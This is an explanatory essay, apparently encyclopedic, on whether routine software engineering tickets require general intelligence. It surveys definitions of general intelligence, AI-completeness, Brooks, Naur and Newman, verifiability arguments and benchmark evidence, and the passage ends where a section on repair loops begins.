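# Does software development require general intelligence, and who has to prove it?

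## What the claim says

Software development, also called software engineering, is the work of deciding what software to build, designing it, writing the code, testing it, running it, and changing it when needs change. Large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large bodies of text, now write code on request, and their progress has made an old question about the limits of automation more pressing. Some people hold that a machine could take over even the ordinary part of a developer's job only if it had general intelligence, roughly the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Others think narrower abilities would be enough. Neither side has a decisive demonstration, so the dispute is partly about which side has to prove its case.

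The ordinary part of the job arrives as tickets, the short written requests that a team works through. In 2025 a commenter on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very fast AI progress, listed some tickets as typical of what a median software engineer handles from day to day. Three of them were, in substance:

- Fix an error that the monitoring service has logged.
- Move the cache (a fast, temporary store of data) from one hosting provider to another.
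- Add a cancellation feature to the product's scans.

None of these tickets requires inventing anything. The commenter thought they were hard because making the right change depends on knowing a lot about the existing infrastructure, code and business. Writing a Pong game in JavaScript, by contrast, takes only the request and a general knowledge of programming. The commenter argued that chatbots of the time could do jobs like the Pong game but not tickets like these.

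### Coding, development and routine work

Coding, meaning writing and changing program text, is one part of software development. In the essay *tl;dr*, Kang and Shaw (2024), two software engineering researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish programmers from engineers by responsibility. Programmers mostly write code towards goals that somebody else has set, while engineers are responsible for a system's design, structure and qualities such as reliability. Kellogg, with about 18 years in the trade, draws a similar distinction in *Software Engineering*. Game artists, linguists and data scientists write a lot of code, but the ones Kellogg worked with could not have passed for software engineers. For Kellogg the job is managing complexity, and what counts as complex depends on the setting. Kellogg's father wrote control software for forklift trucks, where every step has a fixed deadline.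 A new engineer there used a standard routine for requesting memory while the program runs. The routine takes an unpredictable amount of time, which was a real problem in that software but would not have been in a web application.

Mistakes outside the code can also cause serious harm. Kang and Shaw cite Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran a runway in 1993, killing two people. The software relied on wheel speed to determine whether the aircraft was on the ground, but the wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway. The error was a false assumption about runways, and checking the code against a specification based on the same assumption would not have exposed it.

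The cancellation ticket has a harmless version of this problem. The code might take a few dozen lines, but somebody also has to decide what happens to the results of a half-finished scan and whether the customer pays for the part that ran, and find out which other parts of the product depend on every scan finishing. A system that writes the code after a person has worked all this out has completed only part of the ticket.

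Kang and Shaw also restate Mary Shaw's 1990 distinction between routine and innovative design. Routine design involves familiar problems, defined in standard ways, and reuses a lot of earlier work. Innovative design involves looking for novel solutions to unfamiliar problems. Real projects usually mix the two, and Kang and Shaw think the innovative parts are the hardest to automate.

"Routine" and "coding" mean different things. The cache ticket is routine because thousands of teams have moved a cache, but most of the effort goes into settings, timing and checking that nothing breaks. Developing a new compression algorithm isn't routine, even though nearly all of the work is coding.

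Routine work can also depend heavily on local knowledge. Kang and Shaw expect generative AI to do well on routine code, because so much similar code exists to train on, and badly on work that relies on tacit knowledge, which people carry in their heads and haven't documented. The tickets combine a familiar type of task with many local details. Much of the later disagreement is about how to interpret those details. If they make each cancellation feature a new problem, routine work involves a lot of adaptation to the unfamiliar. But if they are mostly more material to read, a system that reads enough of it could manage with known solutions.

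### Three senses of general intelligence

People in this debate use "general intelligence" to mean at least three things, often without saying which. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to the research on human testing, even though that research defines the term.

That definition is statistical. Early in the twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's results on seemingly unrelated intelligence tests were correlated, and he proposed a single common factor, *g*, to account for it. Researchers extract *g* by factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores. In the simplest version of the model,

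score of a person on a test = (weight of that test × the person's *g*) + a remainder,

where the weight expresses how strongly the test reflects the common factor. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares *g* to physical fitness. Sprint times, marathon times and sit-ups would correlate across a population too, and one could extract a "physical *g*", but a very fit person still could not cope with the surface of Venus. Not everyone accepts that *g* reflects anything general in the mind. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik's flat denial that general intelligence exists, artificial or natural, and reports the view of other critics that the tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions.

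In this sense, the claim means little when applied to a single machine, because *g* summarises how the members of a population differ, and one program on its own has scores but no position in a population. A testable version of the claim is that whatever drives scores on other mental tests also drives scores on programming, among people or among a large collection of AI models. But even a very strong correlation would show only that programming skill and the other abilities go together in the population tested, not that programming skill cannot exist without them.

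Chollet himself defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its built-in knowledge and experience to learn new skills. The definition applies over a stated range of tasks and takes into account how much those tasks differ from what the system has met before. He refuses to measure intelligence by skill alone because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. With unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to handle anything else. Chollet also built ARC, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzles, and AI developers now report scores on its later versions.

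He grades how far a system can go beyond what it has met:

- Local generalization covers new instances of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in pictures the system has not seen.
- Broad generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
- Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks across a wide range of domains. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples outside biology.

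On this account, the necessity claim is that tickets vary too much for any obtainable stock of training data and built-in knowledge to cover them, so only efficient learning on the job could. This is a substantial claim that could well be true or false. But Chollet treats general intelligence as a spectrum, not as something a system has or lacks, so anyone who says that a system "lacking general intelligence" could not do the tickets has to say where on the spectrum the lack begins. Software work might need broad generalization within software but nothing like the extreme kind. The claim would then be false as stated, although its defenders would be right that local generalization is not enough.

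The remaining sense is human-level breadth. This is what most people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and auditory processing. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

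Under this definition, the literal claim is hard to believe. A full score requires speech recognition and a sense of rhythm, yet deaf engineers do work such as moving caches. A defender can reply that only some of the ten abilities matter and point to memory, since a developer who retains nothing of what the team decided last month will probably get the cancellation ticket wrong. That is a fair reply, but it replaces the original claim with one about memory and perhaps reasoning, which a system could have without having all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure cognitive abilities rather than specialised, economically valuable know-how, and that their score does not directly predict automation.

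The same evidence can lead to opposite verdicts depending on which sense of general intelligence is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several families of definition to the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified under definitions based on performance, but was not under those based on psychometric profile or skill acquisition. Under economic definitions, it could not be judged without evidence that the systems replace labour. The exercise is an illustration rather than a measurement, because one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 sources.

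The same thing would happen if an AI system cleared all three tickets tomorrow without help. Someone who defines general intelligence by performance might conclude that the system has it, and the necessity claim would stand. Someone who follows Chollet might conclude that the system's skill came from training data rather than general intelligence, which would refute the claim. If the definition of general intelligence includes the ability to do ordinary programming jobs, the claim is true by definition, and no test could count against it.

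### "AI-complete" and "AGI-complete"

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s for tasks that supposedly require general intelligence. She modeled it on "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

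The borrowed term, *AI-complete*, was looser. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applies it to problems whose solution presupposes human-level machine intelligence, and adds that such a problem is "just too hard". Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. According to the entry, all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context information and "intelligence" the problems seemed to need. That remark is dated 1991 in the 1991 edition and 2003 in a later one. The commenter with the tickets also suspected that context was the main obstacle.

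In 2012 Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tried to make the idea formal, and programming was one of the cases. The construction starts from a "Human Oracle", an imaginary function that can compute whatever any human mind could. The steps are then as follows:

1. An AI problem is one that the Human Oracle can solve.
2. An AI problem is AI-complete if a fast procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test qualifies. In this test a machine has to converse so that its replies pass for a person's, and any question with an answer can serve as a line in the conversation.
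3. A problem is AI-hard if a solver for it would also give a fast way to solve some AI-complete problem.
4. "Programming" means taking a description in ordinary language and producing code that meets all its requirements, stated and unstated.
5. Given a perfect solver for Programming, one can pass the Turing test. For each remark from the judge, assign the solver a program that replies to that remark as an average human would.

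Yampolskiy therefore classifies Programming as AI-hard rather than AI-complete, because some assignments are beyond the Human Oracle. When he wrote, for example, nobody was known to be able to write a program that passes the Turing test.

The argument covers unrestricted programming, and it works only because the solver must accept any assignment, including one to impersonate a human being. No part of it applies to a routine task such as moving a cache. Hard problems often have easy restricted versions, and Yampolskiy excludes chess from the AI-complete problems for the related reason that a starting position on a standard board can encode only limited information. Tickets are also written in ordinary language, so a customer could request a perfect impersonator, but that ticket would no longer be routine.

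"AGI-complete" is the same idea with the newer abbreviation. Yampolskiy reports a forerunner from 2010, when Demasi and colleagues sorted problems into classes that included "AGI-Bound" (solving them requires human-level intelligence) and "AGI-Hard" (at least as hard as any AGI-Bound problem). LessWrong's *AI-complete* page defines the older term as meaning that solving the problem is equivalent to creating AGI, but notes that people mostly use it to convey how hard something feels. In the present debate, calling a task AGI-complete usually means something weaker than equivalence, namely that no system without general intelligence could do it. A system that did the task would not necessarily provide a solution to every other problem.

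### The necessity claim

The claim is that *no system that lacks general intelligence could do routine software work*. This wording is a reconstruction of a position that people mostly hold informally.

"No system" covers machines nobody has built yet, and "could" makes the claim about what is possible, so the failures of existing products don't prove it. "Routine software work" means the whole ticket, including finding out what the request involves, but not innovative design. "Do" has to mean finishing the work to a standard the team would accept, without a person supplying the hard parts. The claim is that general intelligence is necessary for this work, not that it is sufficient.

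A single system would refute the claim if it did the work of software development and lacked general intelligence in the sense the claimant had in mind. People tend to overlook the second condition. An impressive coding result shows at most that a system meets the first.

People often defend the necessity claim by arguing for a different one, such as that human programmers use general intelligence. They probably do, but how people do a task does not settle what the task requires. Human chess players probably use general intelligence too. In 1973, as Chollet recalls, the AI pioneer Allen Newell took chess to involve planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and researchers assumed a chess machine would need these general abilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without them, using methods that carried over only to similar board games. Software may well differ from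 chess in the ways that matter.

Another claim people substitute for the necessity claim is that current AI cannot do the job. The commenter with the tickets said this about the chatbots of 2025, and such a statement applies only to the AI of its time. Current AI might fail only because nobody has yet built a narrow system that can do the work, in which case the necessity claim is false. If a later system does the work, the necessity claim could still be true, because that system might have general intelligence.

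Another claim is that the occupation will survive. Kang and Shaw argue for a version of this. They compare generative AI to compilers, the programs that translate higher-level languages into machine instructions. Compilers eliminated some machine-level programming jobs and created jobs programming in the new languages. Kang and Shaw expect requirements and high-level design to stay in human hands because they depend on judgement and tacit knowledge. But they grant that AI may automate some routine development processes, and they never say that this would require general intelligence. A profession can survive the automation of its routine work, as they expect this one to, and it could also disappear because a machine with general intelligence had arrived.

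## Arguments that software work needs general intelligence

Some people have asserted that software work needs general intelligence, but few have defended the claim at length. Around 2017 the programmer edA‑qa mort‑ora‑y wrote in *Programming won't be automated, or it already has been* that removing programmers altogether would take essentially human-level AI, because the crux of the job is turning vague and often confusing requirements into something usable. But mort‑ora‑y conceded that machines will replace programmers who only turn structured feature requests into code, and told a reader that the conclusion depends on how one defines what a programmer does. It isn't obvious whether an ordinary ticket is closer to a structured request or a vague requirement.

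Four arguments could support the claim that completing software tickets requires general intelligence. Most of their premises come from people who were arguing for something else, such as higher status for programmers or more modest hopes for new tools. In those cases, the final step, to the conclusion that general intelligence is needed, is a reconstruction.

### The variety of things people ask for

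One argument that software development requires general intelligence is based on the variety of things people order software for, such as accountancy, surgery, forklift trucks and tax collection. It is a reduction, as in complexity theory, meant to show that a solution to one problem would also solve all the others.

1. For any human activity, somebody can request a program that supports it or carries it out.
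2. Writing a good program for an activity requires understanding the activity.
3. So a system that can write any program on request must be able to understand any human activity.
4. A system that can understand any human activity has general intelligence.

Yampolskiy's proof about unrestricted programming is a formal argument related to this one. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, made a more practical version after years of building programming tools at MIT. They criticized what they called the "cocktail party" description of automatic programming, in which a customer who knows nothing about programming writes a brief requirement, and a system that knows nothing about the customer's field turns it into an efficient program. They replied that a description can be brief only if the listener knows the subject at least as well as the speaker and can fill in what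 is missing. A system that served customers in every field would therefore have to be an expert in every field, and they saw no hint that AI was near such "superhuman" performance.

They had first made these points in a 1988 article. Aalto University's *Automated Software Engineering Myth*, a course page about that article, adds that the system would need expertise in fields that nobody has invented yet. This strengthens the argument because developers could in principle give a system knowledge of every existing field, but it would have to learn a new one for itself, and Chollet defines intelligence as efficient learning.

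Like Yampolskiy's proof, all of this concerns a system that must accept any request, but the necessity claim is about routine requests. A system could handle every ticket at one accounting firm without being able to program a surgical robot.

Human programmers don't meet the universal standard either. Rich and Waters describe how a large company might get a new accounting system. A manager writes a short, vague requirement, and an accounting expert expands it into a detailed one. A systems analyst who knows a lot about both accounting and software turns that into a specification, and a programmer writes the code from it. The programmer needs to know only a little accounting, but one who knew none would probably not produce a working system. Even a machine that took over all four jobs would need expertise only in accounting and software.

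Rich and Waters thought that a limited version of the cocktail party system was already feasible. The full system was supposed to deal directly with end users, work in any field and need no human help. They thought that a system could have any two of these features, but that having all three was impossible in practice. With the technology of 1992, developers could build a fully automatic program generator for end users if they chose a narrow enough field.

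One argument for general intelligence is that narrow tools fail as soon as a customer wants something slightly unusual. Henderson argues in *We can't automate the programmer* that a general tool works only while customers accept fairly standard solutions. A fully generic tool would be a programming language and would need trained people to operate it. This fairly describes tools that need exact instructions, but a language model accepts an ordinary request with gaps in it, so it is a third option. It might still fill the gaps badly, but that is a problem of specification rather than of the number of fields involved.

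The reduction argument therefore applies to a universal programmer and to software for new kinds of activity. For routine work, it shows only that the system must know something about the customer's business.

### Requirements that nobody can complete

A more serious argument is based on gaps in the request. It starts from the distinction Brooks (1986) drew in *No Silver Bullet* between essential and accidental difficulties in software. Essential difficulties come from the interlocking concepts that make up a program. Accidental difficulties come from expressing those concepts in a programming language and running them on a particular machine. In the cancellation ticket, getting the syntax right is accidental, while deciding what happens to a half-finished scan is essential.

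Brooks thought that the essential part had four properties that no tool would remove:

- **Complexity.** Programs contain few repeated elements, because programmers turn similar parts into a single shared one, and the interactions multiply as a program grows.
- **Conformity.** Software has to fit other systems and institutions, whose rules are often arbitrary.
- **Changeability.** Successful software always gets changed, because users find new uses for it and because it outlives the machines it was first written for.
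- **Invisibility.** Software has no natural shape in space, so nobody can check it against a drawing as an architect checks a floor plan.

Routine work has these properties too. Moving a cache between hosting providers mostly means conforming to the new provider's settings, which differ from the old provider's only because different people designed them.

Brooks used the distinction to make a point about productivity. If a fraction *a* of all effort goes on accidental difficulties, and a perfect tool reduces that part to nothing, then

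speed-up = 1 / (1 − *a*).

A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 0.9. If half of the effort is accidental, the best possible tool only doubles productivity. Brooks believed that the accidental share was well below 0.9, so he expected no single development to bring a tenfold gain within a decade. That forecast is not directly about general intelligence. Brooks did doubt that AI would help much, but he was thinking of speech recognition, image recognition and expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. He thought such tools might make it easier to say things, but that the hard part was deciding what to say.

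Rich and Waters argue that a customer can't decide everything in advance because there is no practical limit to what needs specifying, even in a trivial case. Their example is withdrawing money from a cash machine. The customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and receives the money. This description leaves out the layout of every screen, what the machine compares the password with, how the bank protects the password records from its own staff, and how quickly the machine must respond. A complete requirement would also list every possible error by the customer, the machine, the central computer and the communication lines, with the right response to each. Some wishes are hard to state at all, such as readable code and a sensible trade-off between quality and cost.

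One can turn these observations into an argument for the necessity claim:

1. The hard part of software development is deciding exactly what the software should do.
2. No written request settles this, even for a simple job.
3. Filling the gaps acceptably takes knowledge of the customer's field and a sense of what the customer wants.
4. Only a system with general intelligence could have enough of both.
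5. So only a system with general intelligence could do ordinary software development.

Neither Brooks nor Rich and Waters asserted the fourth step, but the argument applies to routine work. Rafał Radziszewski, commenting on mort‑ora‑y's post, observed that people who want a feature think about the case where everything goes right, while a programmer has to think about all the other cases. In the cancellation ticket, for example, nearly all the difficulty lies in cases the request doesn't mention.

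The same authors give the best reply, which is that human programmers also receive incomplete requirements and cope by guessing, asking and revising. Rich and Waters recommend that machines do the same by making reasonable assumptions about whatever the requirement leaves out, explaining them to the user, and changing them when the user objects. Brooks goes further and says that clients can't specify a modern product correctly until they have tried some versions of it. He recommends building quick prototypes and growing a system a little at a time. In the cancellation case, a system might assume that customers keep partial results and pay nothing for a cancelled scan. If it puts both assumptions at the top of its proposed change, a product manager can correct them in a minute.

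This works well when a wrong guess is easy to see and fix, but badly when nobody notices the assumption, as with the wet runway in the Lufthansa accident. Human developers made that mistake, though, so the possibility of such mistakes doesn't by itself show that a machine would need general intelligence to do as well as human developers ordinarily do.

Needing broad knowledge is also weak evidence of needing general intelligence. According to course notes from the University of Texas at Austin, Rich and Waters attributed the benefits of automatic programming "almost exclusively" to the reuse of knowledge in their 1988 article. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence applies here, because a model trained on a lot of text about billing may be able to state what companies usually charge for unfinished jobs without being able to learn a new trade. A defender of the argument would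 have to show that working out what a particular company wants takes more than wide reading and a few questions.

In *The Specification Paradox*, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue that as AI gets better at generating software, good results depend more on correct and complete specifications written by people. They say that language models do not independently negotiate requirements, infer an organisation's unstated aims or resolve conflicts between the people involved. An experienced developer might query a contradictory requirement, whereas a model may write plausible code that includes the contradiction. They also warn that one wrong reading can spread through the code, tests and documentation, so the tests won't catch it.

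That last danger is real, but Sirqueira and Faciroli's evidence gives little support to the claim that software work needs general intelligence. They cite an experiment on regulatory compliance in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when researchers gave it whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences. Two other models also roughly doubled their scores. Sirqueira and Faciroli take this to show how much specifications and context matter. It does, but the same model did about twice as well with more to read and no gain in intelligence. To support their position, they would need a test in which a model is free to ask questions and fails to ask the right ones, and they don't describe one.

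Alenezi (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, argues that automating code production does not by itself automate software engineering, because the hardest problems involve understanding, coordination and judgement. This may well be right about the agents of 2026. If people decide what to build and agents carry it out, the deciding is still human work. But this is a claim about current AI, not a claim that software development requires general intelligence.

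### The theory in the programmers' heads

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, gives a reason to think that a system with all the documents and the ability to ask any question would still lack something. For Naur, the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with its part of the world, and the code and documents are secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

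Naur's main example is a compiler. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to cover a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, full documentation, further written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler, even though the documentation discussed them at length. The additions would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless.

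Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines of code that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked with it for years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documents that would help them. Teams at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance on using the system, yet they regularly had problems that the experienced programmers could easily solve.

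According to Naur, no document could have closed this gap. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and he thinks rules can't capture this kind of similarity. He compares it with recognising faces, tunes or the taste of wine. A programmer also has to decide which parts of the world are relevant to the program, and Naur says only someone who "understands the whole world" can do that. He concludes that rebuilding a program's theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible".

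As an argument for the necessity claim, this becomes:

1. Changing a program well requires having its theory.
2. Having the theory involves judgements of similarity and relevance that nobody can write down as rules.
3. Only a system with general intelligence could make such judgements.
4. So only a system with general intelligence could change programs well.

Naur thought that the theory was "inextricably bound to human beings", which would rule out every machine, however intelligent. To argue that software work needs general intelligence, one has to suppose instead that a generally intelligent machine could have such a theory and a narrower one could not.

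Of the four arguments, this one applies most directly to routine work, because much of that work is changing existing programs. Group B, for example, wanted only a modest extension. An engineer who stops a logged error with a patch, without understanding why the code was written as it was, adds a little to the decay Naur describes.

A reply can accept nearly all of Naur's observations. He defines a theory by what its owner can do, so one can ask which behaviour would show that a machine has it. For the scanning product, his three marks of having a theory suggest these tests:

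- **Explain.** Can the system say which part of the customer's activity each piece of the scanning code corresponds to?
- **Justify.** Can it say why scans wait in a queue instead of starting at once, and what would go wrong if they did not?
- **Modify.** Can it add cancellation in a way that the original developers recognise as fitting their design?

Language models easily produce fluent explanations, so the first two tests need some care. An examiner could ask the system to predict what a change will break, then make the change to check the prediction. The last test is harder to pass with fluent explanations alone. Naur's example suggests having the original team review the proposed changes without knowing who wrote them, and checking years later whether the design has survived.

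If a machine passed all these tests, a follower of Naur could still deny that it had a theory, but would then have to accept that the work doesn't require one. Failing would not show that the machine lacked general intelligence, because the members of group B also failed, and they were competent, highly motivated people who had general intelligence but lacked long experience with that particular compiler and its makers.

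Naur's point about rules is also a weaker argument against machines than it once was. Computers now recognise faces, one of his examples, by learning from pictures rather than by following written criteria. A fairly narrow system can therefore sometimes learn to make a judgement even when people cannot state the rules for it.

The remaining dispute is whether a machine can get a program's theory from the material available to it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) sets out both views. On Naur's view, the model cannot learn the theory, so the programmer has to build and retain it. The opposing view is that writing can convey a program's theory, and that well-written natural language does so very well. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the second view further. It points out that coding agents retain nothing between sessions, and concludes that the theory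 must exist outside them, mainly in the code, where people can also inspect and run it.

The second paper shows where the theory would have to be for such agents to have it, but not that code can hold it. In Naur's example, group B had annotated code and a lot of careful prose, and still missed the point of the design. But Naur weakens his own claim of impossibility by adding that a new team's attempt to revive a program would be costly and might produce a different theory from the original. A different theory may be good enough for many tickets.

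### Projects that don't divide into tasks

The experienced programmers in Naur's example had learned from years of work on the same system. Steve Newman, one of the three people who built the program that became Google Docs, makes this kind of learning central to *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, a late 2025 essay on the blog Second Thoughts. Someone who finishes a task on a large project also gains a better understanding of the problem, a trick for testing, or a small doubt that, combined with twenty others, later changes the whole approach. If a separate agent does each task and then loses its memory, this learning is lost.

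Newman compares two projects. The first version of what became Google Docs took three people about four months, or roughly one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads, fixed problems as they came up, and didn't worry about the long-term consequences of their decisions. Scalyr, a company Newman founded in 2011, spent around 100 person-years building a system for searching huge quantities of log data. The system ran on thousands of servers, so the team couldn't fix faults one at a time. Somebody had to review a month of operational problems and find one change that would eliminate a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new direction and then years rebuilding parts of the system to follow it.

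The essay is partly an answer to people who expect an AI system that can complete one-month projects to soon manage projects of any size, because it will already know how to plan and correct its mistakes. Newman thinks large projects require further skills: picking out the details that matter, continuing to learn, and noticing which of one's methods are not working. In his view, software engineering will not be fully automated until AI systems can lead projects of 100 person-years or more.

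One more premise would turn this into an argument for the necessity claim:

1. Full automation of software development includes running large projects.
2. Large projects do not divide into separate tasks, because what people learn on one task changes how they should do the others.
3. Running such a project therefore takes continual learning, judgement about what matters, and reflection on one's own methods.
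4. Only a system with general intelligence could have these abilities to the degree required.
5. So full automation of software development requires general intelligence.

The fourth step is not Newman's. His essay is about how long automation will take, and he allows that a breakthrough could speed it up.

The conclusion is also about *full* automation, while the necessity claim is about routine work. Choosing a new strategy for a company in trouble is innovative work, but most of the dozens of engineers at Scalyr presumably weren't doing it on most days. Newman adds that he could never have built Scalyr in 2005. He already had general intelligence then, but by 2011 he had also worked on large projects at Google, and he went on learning at Scalyr. This suggests that large projects depend heavily on specialised experience. A defender can answer that only a general intelligence can gain such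 experience on the job. That is a better argument than the original one, but it needs its own evidence.

Part of Newman's case does apply to tickets. A developer who closes hundreds of tickets on one product gets better at handling the next ticket, but an agent that forgets everything does not. Hendrycks and colleagues reported memory scores that suggest this gap was real in 2025. An agent might narrow it by writing notes for its later sessions. Whether those notes can replace a colleague's experience is the same question as whether documents can convey what Naur calls the theory of a program.

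Newman used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, to estimate how far AI still has to go. In late 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. By his count, reaching 100 person-years would take about 16 more doublings. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which would be at least three of those doublings in well under a year. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its set of tasks in between and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. As Newman noted, the tasks are also ones that a computer can grade automatically, which leaves out much of what made Scalyr hard.

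### Obstacles that engineers have listed

The four arguments work down from general ideas about software. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, instead list nine problems that the AI systems of their time had with the work:

- using tools effectively, collaborating with people, and planning over long stretches of work
- coping with very large codebases, understanding what the code in them means, handling rare languages and specialised libraries, and keeping up with new versions of libraries
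- solving problems that are logically complex or unlike the training data
- measuring progress with good tests

None of the problems Gu and colleagues list is a lack of general intelligence as such. They propose work on data, training, search and tools, and expect that most routine development work can eventually be automated, leaving people to decide what to build and how to balance difficult trade-offs. One can therefore accept their whole list and still reject the claim that software work needs general intelligence.

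They also distinguish a task's scope, meaning how much of the codebase it affects, from its logical complexity. This helps explain why a ticket can be both routine and hard. Refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does, often requires little difficult reasoning, but a small change can spread through an entire codebase. One team spent a year moving its code from one version of Scala to the next, working around incompatible libraries and missing features. The cache ticket is a small job of the same type. Logical complexity is the obstacle that looks most like a demand for general reasoning, and it matters more for new algorithms than for most tickets.

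Two of the nine problems have clearly eased. Agents now use tools well enough to read a codebase, run its tests and submit changes for review, and Alenezi cites a collection of 456,535 such submissions from five coding agents. Planning over longer stretches has also improved, if METR's measurements are a fair guide. This progress is evidence against the view that either problem is permanent, but it does not show that a narrow system overcame them, because the models that got better at software also got better at much else.

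Progress on understanding codebases and working with people is less clear. Alenezi reports that project maintainers accept agents' submissions less often than people's, and that agents' changes tend to alter less of the code's structure. These findings are roughly what one would expect from programmers who can write code but lack the theory of the program, though they would also fit agents that mostly receive small jobs.

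Measurement has, if anything, become harder since Gu and colleagues wrote, when SWE-bench, a collection of real reported issues for AI systems to fix, was one of the standard tests. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rated the human-checked version as flawed. OpenAI had audited 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. A system's failure on those problems may be due more to the test than to the system's level of intelligence.

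## Arguments that narrower abilities are enough

Automatic tests are also central to the case that narrower abilities are enough. A computer can run code and report whether it did what it should, which isn't true of most other work, and one argument starts from that difference. Two others concern how people could organise the work, either by splitting it among specialised systems or by writing down the engineering process so that machines can carry it out. Hardly any of the people behind these arguments were responding to the claim that software development requires general intelligence. They were mostly explaining which tasks AI takes over fastest, or how to get better software, so the conclusion that general intelligence isn't needed usually has to be inferred from what they wrote.

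### Work that a machine can check

The AI researcher Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, a blog post from November 2025, starts with the computers of the 1980s. Back then, the best clue to whether a computer would take over a task was whether somebody could specify it, that is, write down exact rules for doing it. Typing and bookkeeping qualified. With neural networks, developers don't write the rules. They set an objective, such as a score to maximise, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until it scores well. Karpathy thinks the best clue is now whether a machine can check the result, because a system can then practise. Practice has three requirements, and code meets all of them fairly well:

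- The system can start a new attempt. With code, it restores the earlier version of the files.
- It can make a lot of attempts. Many programs run in seconds.
- Some automated process can score each attempt. With code, this is usually a set of tests.

According to Karpathy's review of 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), language models that companies trained on automatically scored mathematics and code puzzles developed strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. The models did not need to be shown these strategies.

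Karpathy expects AI to improve quickly at tasks whose results can be checked, including coding, and possibly to surpass the best human experts at them. He expects slower progress on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. A software ticket, such as a request to add a cancellation feature, belongs in both groups because a machine can test the resulting code and writing it depends on context. The commenter on *AI 2027* thought tickets were hard because of that need for context.

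*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a competition built on Chollet's puzzles, comes closer to saying that such work doesn't need general intelligence. It concludes that the reasoning systems of 2025, language models that work through a problem at length before answering, can reliably automate a domain if the training data covers enough of the relevant knowledge and the task gives feedback that a machine can verify, and that this needs "no new science". It also says that these systems still have many flaws to overcome before they amount to AGI. Together, these claims imply that some domains can be automated without AGI. One of the report's examples is competitive programming, where an AI system got a perfect score at a 2025 international contest. The report doesn't say that software development as a whole meets the two conditions.

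The argument would then run as follows:

1. Current methods can automate a task if the system has the relevant knowledge and a machine can check the result.
2. Routine software work meets both conditions.
3. A system built with these methods need not have general intelligence.
4. So a system without general intelligence could do routine software work.

The knowledge condition looks easy to meet for the general part of a ticket, because so much has been written about caches and error logs. Local details are missing from the training data, so the system has to read them in the company's own files while it works. Cost may slow adoption, but it has no bearing on whether the work requires general intelligence. ARC Prize (2025) notes that gathering knowledge and building automatic checks is expensive, specialised work, and that many, perhaps most, of the problems current methods could automate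 are still too costly to automate.

A good check can also reduce how much a system has to generalise. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* discusses AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves the best ones. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones. Researchers normally judge a learning system by its results on problems it hasn't seen, but AlphaEvolve can work on this one problem alone. A software team is often in a similar position, since it wants cancellation to work in its own product and doesn't care whether the solution works anywhere else.

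### The repair loop

The checks are useful again once training is over. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 essay, Ryan Greenblatt explains how a system can use them to get through very long programming jobs:

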